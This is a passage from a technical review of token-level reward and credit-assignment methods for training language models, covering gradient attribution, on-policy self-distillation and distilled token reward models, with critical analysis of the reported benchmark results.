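|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

(The paper gives the frozen copy's RaR-Science score as 43.3 here and 43.5 in its main table.)

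Using a judge with 20 times as many parameters raised the HealthBench score by only 1.4 points, even though that judge appears to be the same model that graded the test, which should have favoured it. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of this size could be noise.

The rubrics probably explain much of the self-judge's success. An example criterion in the judge's prompt concerns the stomach problems that iron supplements can cause, and a judge only needs to find this fact in the answer, not know it already. The rubrics are outside knowledge, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the policy's own potential instead of outside knowledge. The small differences between judges are therefore weak evidence that a self-judge could match a larger one without a rubric. The paper also doesn't measure how often each judge's verdicts were right,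 which would compare them more directly.

### Redistributing the score of a reasoning step

In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (CVPR, 2026), Wu, Tan and colleagues apply gradient attribution to a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), is "training-free" only in that it uses an existing reward model unchanged. That model is an external judge already trained to recognise correct steps.

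P2T compares each token with a padding token, a filler that software uses to bring texts to the same length, instead of with zeros:

attribution score = gradient · (token's embedding − padding token's embedding)

Wu and colleagues argue that the padding token means little within a solution but, unlike a list of zeros, is an input the reward model has received before. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, comparing with the padding token gave an average score of 53.8% on seven maths benchmarks, against 51.4% for zeros. Comparing with the token that ends a response gave the lowest average, 50.3%, perhaps because that token itself affects how complete the reward model rates a solution.

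P2T then gives each token the full score of its step plus a bonus:

token reward = step score × (1 + c × token's share of the influence)

where c is about 0.5. If the step score is negative, the bonus becomes an extra penalty. The trainer adds this reward to the usual GRPO advantage, which comes from checking the final answer. It uses each token's own reward, not its return, so P2T avoids Grad2Reward's position effect.

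Plain GRPO averaged 48.0% on the seven benchmarks. Adding the step scores without redistribution raised the average to 50.6%, and redistributing them within steps raised it to 53.8%. The last gain is surprisingly large, since redistribution changes the rewards only slightly. In a step of 100 tokens, a token with a tenth of the total influence gets 1.05 times the step score, compared with 1.005 times for the average token.

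It is also unclear which formula produced these results. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues computed the shares with a softmax of the signed scores. Their October 2026 revision uses the absolute value of each score, yet reports the same benchmark results. Both versions include an ablation with results of 52.6% and 53.8%, but the first describes it as a comparison of two ways to estimate the gradient, and the second as a comparison of signed and unsigned scores.

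Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, found no clear benefit from P2T when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base to follow general instructions. It won 36.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 37.4% for plain GRPO. When people compared answers from four methods on 120 prompts, they judged P2T's answer best for 15.0% of prompts and GRPO's best for 16.7%. These results suggest that P2T's gains in maths may not carry over to other tasks, but they don't refute those gains, because the reward model here scored whole answers instead of steps.

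### A blank is not the alternative

Hu and colleagues argue that a token's influence on the reward model differs from the effect of training on that token. Making one token more likely makes others less likely, so the useful comparison is with what the policy might have generated instead. Suppose the policy generates "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris", having given "Paris" a probability of 99%. Blanking "Paris" could change the verdict, so the word gets a high attribution score even though the policy has almost nothing left to learn at that position.

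Hu and colleagues' method, DATC, combines the reward model's gradient with the policy's probabilities for every candidate token. It estimates whether the planned update at each position would raise the reward, and gives more weight to the positions where it would. DATC won 49.6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, 12 points more than plain GRPO, and took about 6% more computing time. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, the win rate fell to 32.6%, so the gain depended on how the weights were assigned to tokens. DATC requires the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary. A self-judge would do so automatically, but these experiments used external reward models.

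Researchers disagree on whether influential tokens should get more credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proposes, for long reasoning, giving smaller weights to the tokens the outcome is most sensitive to.

### When the verdict is wrong

Gradients can show which tokens influenced the judge's verdict, but not whether the verdict was right. Suppose the criterion is that the answer gives the correct city, and the judge wrongly outputs True for "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889." The verdict depends mostly on "Rome", so an accurate attribution method would give that word the largest share of the reward. Better attribution would reinforce the false word more precisely. This is a particular risk with a frozen self-judge, because it shares the policy's initial errors. Long training on self-judgement can also end in collapse.

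In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues present their trained policy's answer to a question about malaria prevention as accurate, but it contains the kind of error that a judge would have to catch. The answer first says that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two main malaria parasites it names, and later that the drug is "effective against most strains of malaria". If a criterion asked only for a list of common drugs, a judge could correctly output True, and the gradient could still assign part of the reward to the later, false claim.

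P2T is partly protected because it also rewards correct final answers, which most open-ended questions don't have. But it still depends heavily on the reward model. Replacing the best of three process reward models with the worst lowered the maths average from 53.8% to 50.0%, a bigger change than the 3.2 points gained by redistributing the step scores. If training becomes unstable, Wu and colleagues recommend checking that the reward model's step scores are reliable on the training data.

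## Scoring tokens by how extra information changes their probability

A model can also score its own tokens without giving the verdict that gradient attribution traces back through the judge. After the policy writes a response, the software runs the model over the same tokens again with extra context in the prompt, such as a worked solution, an error message or a critique. A token gets a positive reward if the extra context makes it more probable and a negative reward if it makes it less probable. The model generates no text during this second pass, so the scoring itself adds little computation.

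### The log-ratio reward

If c stands for the extra context and the prefix is the part of the response before the token, then

token reward = log p(token | prompt, prefix, c) − log p(token | prompt, prefix)

Suppose the policy again writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889", and c is the reference answer "It opened in Paris in 1889." The model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.20 without c and 0.05 with it, so the reward for "Rome" is log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39. Adding c raises the probability of "1889" from 0.30 to 0.60, so its reward is log(0.60 / 0.30) = +0.69. In the simplest version, the trainer uses each reward directly as that token's advantage.

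The rewards for a whole response add up to something easy to interpret. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the response, so the logarithms add:

sum of rewards = log p(response | prompt, c) − log p(response | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, p(response | prompt, c) equals p(response | prompt) × p(c | prompt, response) / p(c | prompt). Substituting this cancels the response's own probability and leaves

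sum of rewards = log p(c | prompt, response) − log p(c | prompt)

The total reward measures how much easier the extra context is to predict after reading the response than before. If the other tokens in the example keep their probabilities, the total is log(0.25 × 2) = −0.69, so adding the response to the prompt halves the probability of the reference answer. The formula doesn't require c to be true, so "Rome" would earn a positive reward if c were a critique claiming that the tower is in Rome.

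Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, derive this result under the stated assumption that the probabilities with and without c fit a single joint distribution over responses and contexts. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a model's answers to two different prompts need not be consistent. The same weights must also produce both probabilities, and using a copy with older weights adds an error term. Usefully, the score doesn't reward a token merely for being easy to predict, whereas ordinary judges tend to favour such low-perplexity text.

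A policy trained only on this reward would stop changing once its probabilities without c matched the model's probabilities with c. The method is therefore a kind of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Here the teacher is the model with c, and the student is the policy without it. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation, because the same model is both teacher and student and the training responses come from the current policy. They call c privileged information, because the model won't have it in normal use.

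A negative reward gives the policy little information about what it should have written. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that penalising a token raises the model's raw scores for the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the policy gives "Paris" a very low probability, penalising "Rome" does little to promote it. Many methods therefore compute the log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, or for the most likely ones, so that "Paris" gets a positive score even though the policy didn't write it.

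### Better and worse versions of an answer

An early method used neither a solution nor feedback. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, showed a model its own answer with an instruction to rewrite it. One prompt asked for a more helpful, correct, coherent and concise version, and the other asked for a worse one. The model never wrote either version. The software only read off the probability of each original token under the two prompts and computed

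token reward = σ(log p(token | better) − log p(token | worse)) − 0.5

A token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 gets +0.17, and every reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The scores came from a frozen self-judge, but they only supplemented another training signal. Zhou and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. An external reward model chose each pair from five responses that the policy generated before this training. With Llama 3 8B, adding the token rewards raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 50.8%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, from 35.9% to 40.3%. Gemma 2 9B gained less than 2 points on each. Zhou and colleagues gave three examples of the token-level effect but did not measure how often the scores were right, since they knew of no benchmark for this.

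### Re-reading with a solution or an error message

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which uses a worked solution as the extra context. The policy receives only a maths problem and writes a response of up to 1,024 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model receives the problem, the solution, and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It then computes next-token probabilities at each position in the policy's response.

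The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Imitating the solutions directly | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

OPSD did this with one short response per problem, while GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD's accuracy advantage is less certain for the larger models. When Zhao and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint, OPSD led at all three model sizes, but after 100 steps it beat GRPO's best checkpoint only at 1.7B.

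These results also come from a method that is similar to the log-ratio reward but not identical to it. The log-ratio reward weights the mismatch at each position by the policy's probabilities (the reverse KL divergence), whereas the main version of OPSD weights it by the teacher's (the forward KL divergence). On AIME 2025, the 1.7B model started at 36.7% and reached 43.9% after 50 steps with forward KL, but only 37.5% with reverse KL. In a separate test with the 4B model, scoring the whole vocabulary did somewhat better than scoring only the tokens the policy wrote.

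Zhao and colleagues found that the solution often changed the probabilities of stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, more than it changed the probabilities of mathematical tokens, so the stylistic words could dominate the training signal. Capping how much any one candidate token could contribute to that signal kept the smallest model's performance from collapsing.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use whatever the environment returns as c when a task has no reference solution. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), was developed at the same time as OPSD. For a failed program, c can include the error message and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem passed the tests, c includes that attempt too. In one small example, the policy writes a function that lists the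 numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the policy rereads its function with this feedback, most tokens keep roughly the same probability, and most of the change is in the part that sets the end of the range.

On recent LiveCodeBench programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. Part of the gain came from the extra information in the feedback rather than from finer credit assignment. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log-ratios so that every token in a response had the same advantage, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less than when each token had its own.

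Two results matter especially for self-judging. First, the method depends on a model's ability to use feedback. It helped the smallest Qwen3 model only slightly, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with it than with GRPO. Second, training was unstable when the teacher always shared the policy's current weights. That run peaked at 36.1% and eventually diverged, while a frozen teacher reached 48.8%. A teacher whose weights slowly followed the policy's reached 49.3%, and one that blended the current and original models reached 50.6%, so some updating can help.

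### Re-reading with a rubric

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical and scientific questions. Its method puts the whole rubric in the prompt of a frozen teacher, whereas Grad2Reward needs a verdict on each criterion. Showing a model the rubric before it answered raised its score by 31 to 46 percentage points, which suggests that the rubric gives the teacher useful information to pass on.

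Training transferred only about 20% of that improvement on the medical questions and 11% on the scientific ones. Averaged over four models and two tests per subject, self-distillation still gained 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, about as much as GRPO with GPT-4o mini as an external judge (5.9 and 4.5). It also avoided about a million judge calls for the medical data alone. However, GRPO with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, reached 39.2% on the main science test, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation.

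The longer GRPO responses contained a larger share of false claims. Another language model extracted the factual claims from 300 medical responses and assessed each one. The share judged false rose from 30.5% before training to 45.1% with GRPO, but only to 35.1% with self-distillation. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a language model's judgement of medical facts.

### Who wrote the extra context?

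"Self-distillation" describes where the probabilities come from. It doesn't tell a reader whether the model worked out for itself what was wrong.

| Method | Extra context | Source of the context | Model that re-reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Instruction to improve or worsen the answer | The researchers | Frozen copy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Worked solution | A stronger model, through the dataset | Frozen copy |
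| Hübotter and colleagues | Error message or successful attempt | Test program, or the policy after passing the tests | Slowly updated copy |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Rubric | The dataset | Frozen copy |

In the last three rows, the decisive information comes from outside the model. Even when the policy wrote the successful program that SDPO uses as context, a test program confirmed that it worked. The gains are evidence that a model can use a correct hint to find faults in its own text, but not that it could supply the hint itself.

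The token scores in T-REG are closer to self-judgement, since the instructions contain no information about the particular answer. But an external reward model chose the pairs used in training. For the whole process to be self-judgement, the model would have to write its own critique c and then score its response against it, with no outside check on either. The total reward would then measure how well the response predicts the critique, even if both contain the same mistake.

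Two experiments partly test this case, and both favour outside information. Rezaei and colleagues replaced the rubric with a reference answer that the same model had written while looking at the rubric. The best medical score fell from 36.8% to 34.0% for the 7B model and from 27.4% to 25.3% for the 3B model, probably because a single answer can leave out criteria. Shen and colleagues used programming problems and varied the context given to a teacher with slowly updated weights. When the teacher saw only the policy's own reasoning trace, accuracy climbed quickly to 57.1% by step 35 and then collapsed to 26.7%. Training was most stable when the teacher saw only the solution. They suggest that without a solution to anchor them, the teacher's predictions increasingly reflected the policy's own output and amplified its noise.

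### Leakage of the solution

Correct context also causes problems. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with OPSD on problems that combine text and images. At test time, the model sometimes wrote "the reference solution says", although its prompt contained no such solution. These references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

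Yang and colleagues trace this to a target the policy can't reach. Suppose a problem has an algebraic solution and an equally good geometric one. The policy doesn't know which of them is in the teacher's prompt, so the best it can do is give both openings some probability. The teacher, however, favours whichever solution it can see. In general,

training loss = mismatch with the teacher's average prediction + I(next token; solution)

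The last term is the mutual information, or how much knowing the solution helps to predict the teacher's next token. The policy can't reduce this term. The term adds nothing to the average update, but each individual update still pushes the policy towards one particular solution. Early in training, the useful part of the update is large. Once the policy is close to the teacher's average, most of what remains is these pushes, and the policy can start to learn which solution went with which problem. This fits the early peak and later decline, though it doesn't prove that the pushes accumulate rather than cancel out.

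Rezaei and colleagues reduced leakage in reasoning models by leaving the private reasoning out of the loss and training only on the final response, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points. Another option is to let a check of the final answer decide the direction of the update. *VASPO* (2026) describes the checked outcome and the teacher's probabilities as complementary signals about the same partial responses. Yang and colleagues combine them as follows:

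token advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)]

Here A is the GRPO advantage, and clip keeps the weight w between 0.8 and 1.2. For a successful response, w is the token's probability with the extra context divided by its probability without it. For a failed response, w is the inverse, so tokens that the context makes less likely get a larger penalty.

In the Eiffel Tower example, GRPO gave every token an advantage of −1.57. With λ = 0.5, "Rome" gets −1.73 and "1889" gets −1.41. The context can no longer turn a penalty into a reward, which limits leakage, but the correct date still gets most of the penalty.

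The method averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks, against 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% before training. The gain over GRPO is surprising because, with the published algorithm and settings, the weights change an advantage by at most 10%, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. A run with the weights shuffled among tokens, like the one Hu and colleagues used to test DATC, would help to show whether it mattered which tokens got which weights.

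### Credit for tokens that fit any problem

Extra context can make a token more probable even if the token has nothing to do with the problem. In a programming example from Shen and colleagues, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. A successful program in the prompt makes such text more likely, whatever the task.

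Their correction, CREDIT, runs the teacher once more with the same response and context but a different problem from the training batch. It then subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability in that setting:

corrected reward = log-ratio reward − 0.1 × log p(token | another prompt, prefix, c)

Suppose two tokens both have a log-ratio reward of 0.69. With the wrong problem, one keeps a probability of 0.50 and the other falls to 0.01. Their corrected rewards are 0.76 and 1.15, respectively. The correction therefore raises the reward for text specific to the problem relative to boilerplate.

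The correction raised SDPO's average across four science subjects and a tool-use test from 66.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% for OLMo-3 7B. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where the confidence interval extended more than 11 points on either side. When the correction was five times its usual strength, the problem-specific signal shrank during training and programming accuracy fell.

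*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a more troubling result by Ichihara and colleagues, who found that OPSD could keep much of its gain when the reference solution was replaced with a worked solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one. If so, some of the benefit comes from showing the teacher what a worked solution looks like, and the scores may not reflect the errors in the response at all.

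### Critiques that follow the response step by step

A reference solution can also penalise correct work that uses a different approach. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) gives an example in which the policy solved a problem correctly but got negative scores throughout because the reference solution used different notation and wording.

They replaced the solution with a critique by an external judge, QwQ-32B, which saw both the response and the reference solution. The judge copied correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. In their examples, correct steps then got positive scores, and the negative scores clustered around the error. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was a frozen copy of it.

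| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution as context | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique as context | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The test had only 30 problems, with 12 responses to each, and the table shows the best checkpoint for each measure. Each problem changes the majority result by 3.3 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

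The copying was essential. When the critique marked a step correct without repeating it, the tokens in that step went back to getting negative scores. The teacher apparently raised their probability because it could copy them from the prompt, not because the judge had approved the step. This makes the critique's accuracy more important, since a judge that copied a wrong step by mistake would probably cause the teacher to reward it.

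### Three checks on the scores

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a change in a token's probability is not the same thing as the token's effect on success, so researchers should test whether the two match. They propose checking whether the scores separate correct from incorrect responses, whether the feedback was written about the same response it helps to score, and what the training algorithm does with the scores.

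In the main experiments, gpt-oss-20b was trained on maths problems and tested on AIME 2025. An external judge read each response and the reference solution, then wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong explanation. A token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

The first check uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Averaged over each response, the token scores had an AUC of 0.505, or 0.474 after an adjustment for length. Yet an external judge with the same information picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the information was available but the token probabilities didn't capture it.

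Comparing the helpful text with no feedback did little better, because the average token scores in correct and incorrect responses were so close (−0.033 and −0.050). Negative averages are expected, because the policy chose its tokens using its probabilities without feedback, and those tokens tend to become less likely when the probabilities change.

Scores that fail this check could still work for individual tokens, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they must fail there too. The scores could rank the options correctly at every position but vary in scale between positions, which could spoil the average for the whole response. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to train on such scores.

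The same check gave a very different result on biology questions, using Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO and the correct answer as context. Without a reasoning trace, the AUC was 0.924 and training raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3%. With a trace, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. Part of the high AUC may come from responses stating the answer that is already in the teacher's prompt. The scores would then still be a useful signal about the outcome, but the AUC would be weaker evidence that they locate errors in the reasoning.

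For the second check, Nguyen and colleagues considered that a critique naturally resembles the response it is about, whether or not the response is correct. In a smaller comparison, feedback on the same response gave an AUC of 0.588. Feedback on another response to the same problem gave 0.512 in one version and 0.416 in another, so removing the resemblance did not uncover a reliable signal. A model that critiques its own responses would face this problem too.

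The third check compared five ways of adding the token scores to an outcome-based advantage. All five reached final accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, against 64.2% for training on outcomes alone. In a related analysis, the 10% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of the total weight from the scores, positive and negative combined. Adding a large enough score to the advantage could reverse the direction of an update, which the multiplicative weights that Yang and colleagues use can't do.

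## Distilling judgements into a small reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a new judgement for every answer the policy writes, which is expensive with a strong judge. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, estimated the cost for a project that trained a model to correct its own factual errors. If Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded each attempted correction, using web search to check the facts, the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Each step had 32,768 attempts, so this comes to about 3.5 cents per attempt.

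Developers usually avoid running the judge during reinforcement learning by distilling it into a smaller network, called a reward model. They have the judge label a fixed set of answers, then train the network to predict those labels. To get token-level rewards, they usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a score at each position. The reward model can then score every token of an answer in one pass. The 8-billion-parameter judge in *Text2Grad* was also a distilled model, but it still had to write out a critique and quotations for each answer.

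None of the methods below has the policy label its own answers. The labels come from external judges, answer keys or existing preference data.

### Labelling search queries word by word

*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this pipeline, built for search engines. In its method, TPPO, the policy generates new queries from a user's past searches and clicks. An external judge, LLaMA 3 70B, labels each word 2 if it is relevant to the user's history, 1 if it is irrelevant, and 0 if it is a separator such as a comma. The judge then labels the whole response on the same scale. A program copies each word's label to all of its tokens.

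The reward model learns to predict these labels from two losses:

token loss = −(label's weight) × log p(judge's label), summed over tokens

whole-response loss = (average token score − whole-response label)²

Suppose a user has been looking up flights to Paris, and the policy proposes "Paris hotels, guitar lessons". With one token per word and one for the comma, the labels are 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.2. If the judge gave the whole response a 1, token scores equal to those labels would have a whole-response loss of 0.04. The token-level loss trains the network to recognise relevant words. The whole-response loss keeps the token scores consistent with the judge's overall score, which Ouyang and colleagues expected to be less noisy. However, their formula uses the most probable label as each token's score. Small changes in the network's weights almost never change that label, so the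 formula as published gives no gradient to train on. The code presumably uses something smoother.

The scale also creates an incentive to write more. "Guitar lessons" adds 2 to the total reward although both words are irrelevant, and ten irrelevant words earn more than four relevant ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore multiply each token's score by

length factor = 1 / (1 + exp(α × (position − suggested length) − 6))

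At the suggested length, the factor is still 0.998. With α = 1, it falls to 0.5 six tokens past that length and to 0.002 after another six. With α = 0.5, it falls half as fast, and the policy still wrote too much. Scoring irrelevant words −1 would have removed the reward for adding them, but adding more relevant words would still have increased the reward.

On an open collection of AOL searches, the judge rated 50.0% of TPPO's responses relevant, compared with 47.7% for PPO with a response-level reward and 41.3% before reinforcement learning. On data from a commercial search engine, TPPO beat PPO by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the judge was the same LLaMA model that had labelled the training data, and in one version of the test it again scored each word first. The results therefore show that the policy got better at producing responses that LLaMA rates as relevant. Both datasets also contained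 the queries that users typed next, which could have provided an independent test.

### Finding the tokens behind a broken rule

TPPO's reward model has to learn both which words matter and whether they are good. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) separates the two for prompts with several constraints, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. A program or an external judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether the answer meets each constraint. A small network called a discriminator then estimates how relevant each token is to that constraint. The large judge still runs during training, but it only outputs yes or no and doesn't mark passages.

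Another language model labelled the discriminator's training data according to three rules:

- If a constraint concerns the whole answer, such as writing in capitals, every token is relevant.
- If it requires something specific, the relevant tokens are those that provide it. If the answer leaves it out, no token is relevant.
- If it forbids something, the relevant tokens are those that break the rule. If the answer obeys it, no token is relevant.

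The discriminator also needs examples of failure, so the researchers produced some deliberately. GPT-5.2 rewrote good answers to break one constraint with as few changes as possible, and Qwen3-4B wrote answers to prompts with one constraint removed. The full set had 62,714 examples. The researchers trained one discriminator from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and another from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using binary cross-entropy:

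loss = −[label × log p + (1 − label) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted relevance, and the label is 1 for a relevant token and 0 for any other.

During reinforcement learning, a token's reward for a constraint is p if the answer meets it and −p if it doesn't. The trainer subtracts the answer's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. For a four-token answer that breaks a constraint, this can give

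| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the two tokens unrelated to the failure get a positive advantage. When an answer meets a constraint, the signs reverse, so the unrelated tokens get a penalty.

The trainer averages these advantages over all the constraints and adds half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage. With one constraint and a GRPO advantage of −1.57, as for the "Rome" answer, the unrelated tokens would get −1.07 and the relevant ones −2.07. This sensibly penalises the relevant tokens more. But in one version of the method, an answer earns a response-level reward only if it meets every constraint. If all the sampled answers fail, their GRPO advantages are 0, and the unrelated tokens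 get +0.5.

As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. If an answer leaves out a required phrase, every token should have a relevance near 0. If the discriminator outputs 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 for such an answer, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, as in the table. *Rubrics to Tokens* says the normalisation neutralises answers whose tokens are uniformly irrelevant, but this happens only if the outputs are almost exactly equal or the software adds a large enough constant to the denominator.

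Even so, the token rewards improved all 12 results in the table below. Each cell gives the percentage of test prompts whose answers met every constraint, first with the all-or-nothing reward alone and then with token rewards added.

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.0 → 85.2 | 33.0 → 34.7 | 74.3 → 76.8 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 → 82.3 | 32.0 → 32.3 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 32.1 → 32.5 |
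| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 → 79.5 | 24.2 → 26.2 | 66.8 → 68.6 | 35.3 → 38.0 |

The gains depended on the quality of the labels. When the researchers gave Qwen3-4B's tokens random relevances, its IFEval score fell from 83.4% before training to 70.4%. When the annotator extracted relevant passages without the three rules, IFEval rose to 85.0% but IFBench fell to 31.0%. Normalising over all the sampled answers together did worse on most tests than normalising within each one.

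### Combining several judges

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used four external judges to reduce the influence of any one judge's errors. Its system, TokenHD, looks for errors in maths solutions that GPT-4o mini wrote. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each quoted the faulty passages. Only 64% of these quotations matched the solution exactly, far fewer than in *Text2Grad*. The rate varied from 27% for the DeepSeek model to 96% for GPT-4.1. After o4-mini repaired the mismatched quotations in up to three rounds, 98% matched.

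A token's label is a weighted average of how often each judge flagged it. Min and colleagues chose the weights so that the labels matched those of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, as closely as possible on a small sample. They measured label quality with the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged tokens are wrong and most wrong tokens get flagged. Adding the two weaker judges to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini lowered the F1 score from 70.0 to 60.2 when all judges had equal weights, but it stayed between 78 and 79 with the fitted weights.

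They then trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 solutions. The table shows the detectors' results on the MATH-500 benchmark, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3.

| Model | F1 on faulty solutions | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
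| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9% |

The smallest detector found errors better than three of the four judges that had labelled its training data. Part of this advantage may come from the fitted weights, which had shifted the training labels towards the two models that supplied the test labels. The larger detector's main benefit is that it raises fewer false alarms. It flagged 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 5.2% for the smallest. This difference would matter if the detector were used as a reward, because each false alarm would penalise correct text.

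Human annotators rated the evaluation labels 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science and 4.55 for code. These labels came from GPT-5 and o3 for maths and science, and from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code. The annotators did not rate the training labels, which came from four cheaper judges. They also had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and approving existing marks is easier than finding every error independently.

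Min and colleagues used TokenHD to choose among ten new solutions to each problem that GPT-4o mini had first got wrong, but did not use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Majority voting was right 25.8% of the time. Choosing the solution with the lowest average error score raised this to 31.8%, and considering only the tenth of tokens with the highest error scores raised it to 34.3%. The best rule, at 35.2%, compared solutions by their lowest token error score, which has no obvious connection with locating errors.

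### Reading a model's activations

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used even smaller networks called probes, which read a language model's internal activations. These activations can contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model can't state it reliably. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was also the policy.

The labels came from an external judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers, and Gemini extracted some 5 million claims from them and checked each one twice with web search. It found 23% unsupported. Gemma then tried to fix the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of its attempts. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. One finds claims in an answer, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction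 succeeded.

During reinforcement learning, the policy has to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim. A correction or retraction that passes basic quality checks gets a reward based on a probe's estimate of whether it succeeded. This reward is more local than a score for the whole answer, but it isn't token-level. The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the policy, so the policy can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

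Computing these rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, a ninetieth of the estimated cost of using Gemini, but this excludes the labels. At 3.5 cents each, Gemini's grades for the 660,000 attempts would have cost about $23,000, and checking 5 million claims would have added more. Labels can be reused in several training runs, but including them makes the saving on the first run much less than ninetyfold.

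The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from successful fixes, and 35 from inserting the fixes into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Adding the same probes and inserted fixes to the original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, already reduced false claims by about 31%. Gemini also graded the final results, although Prasad and colleagues manually audited samples of its labels.

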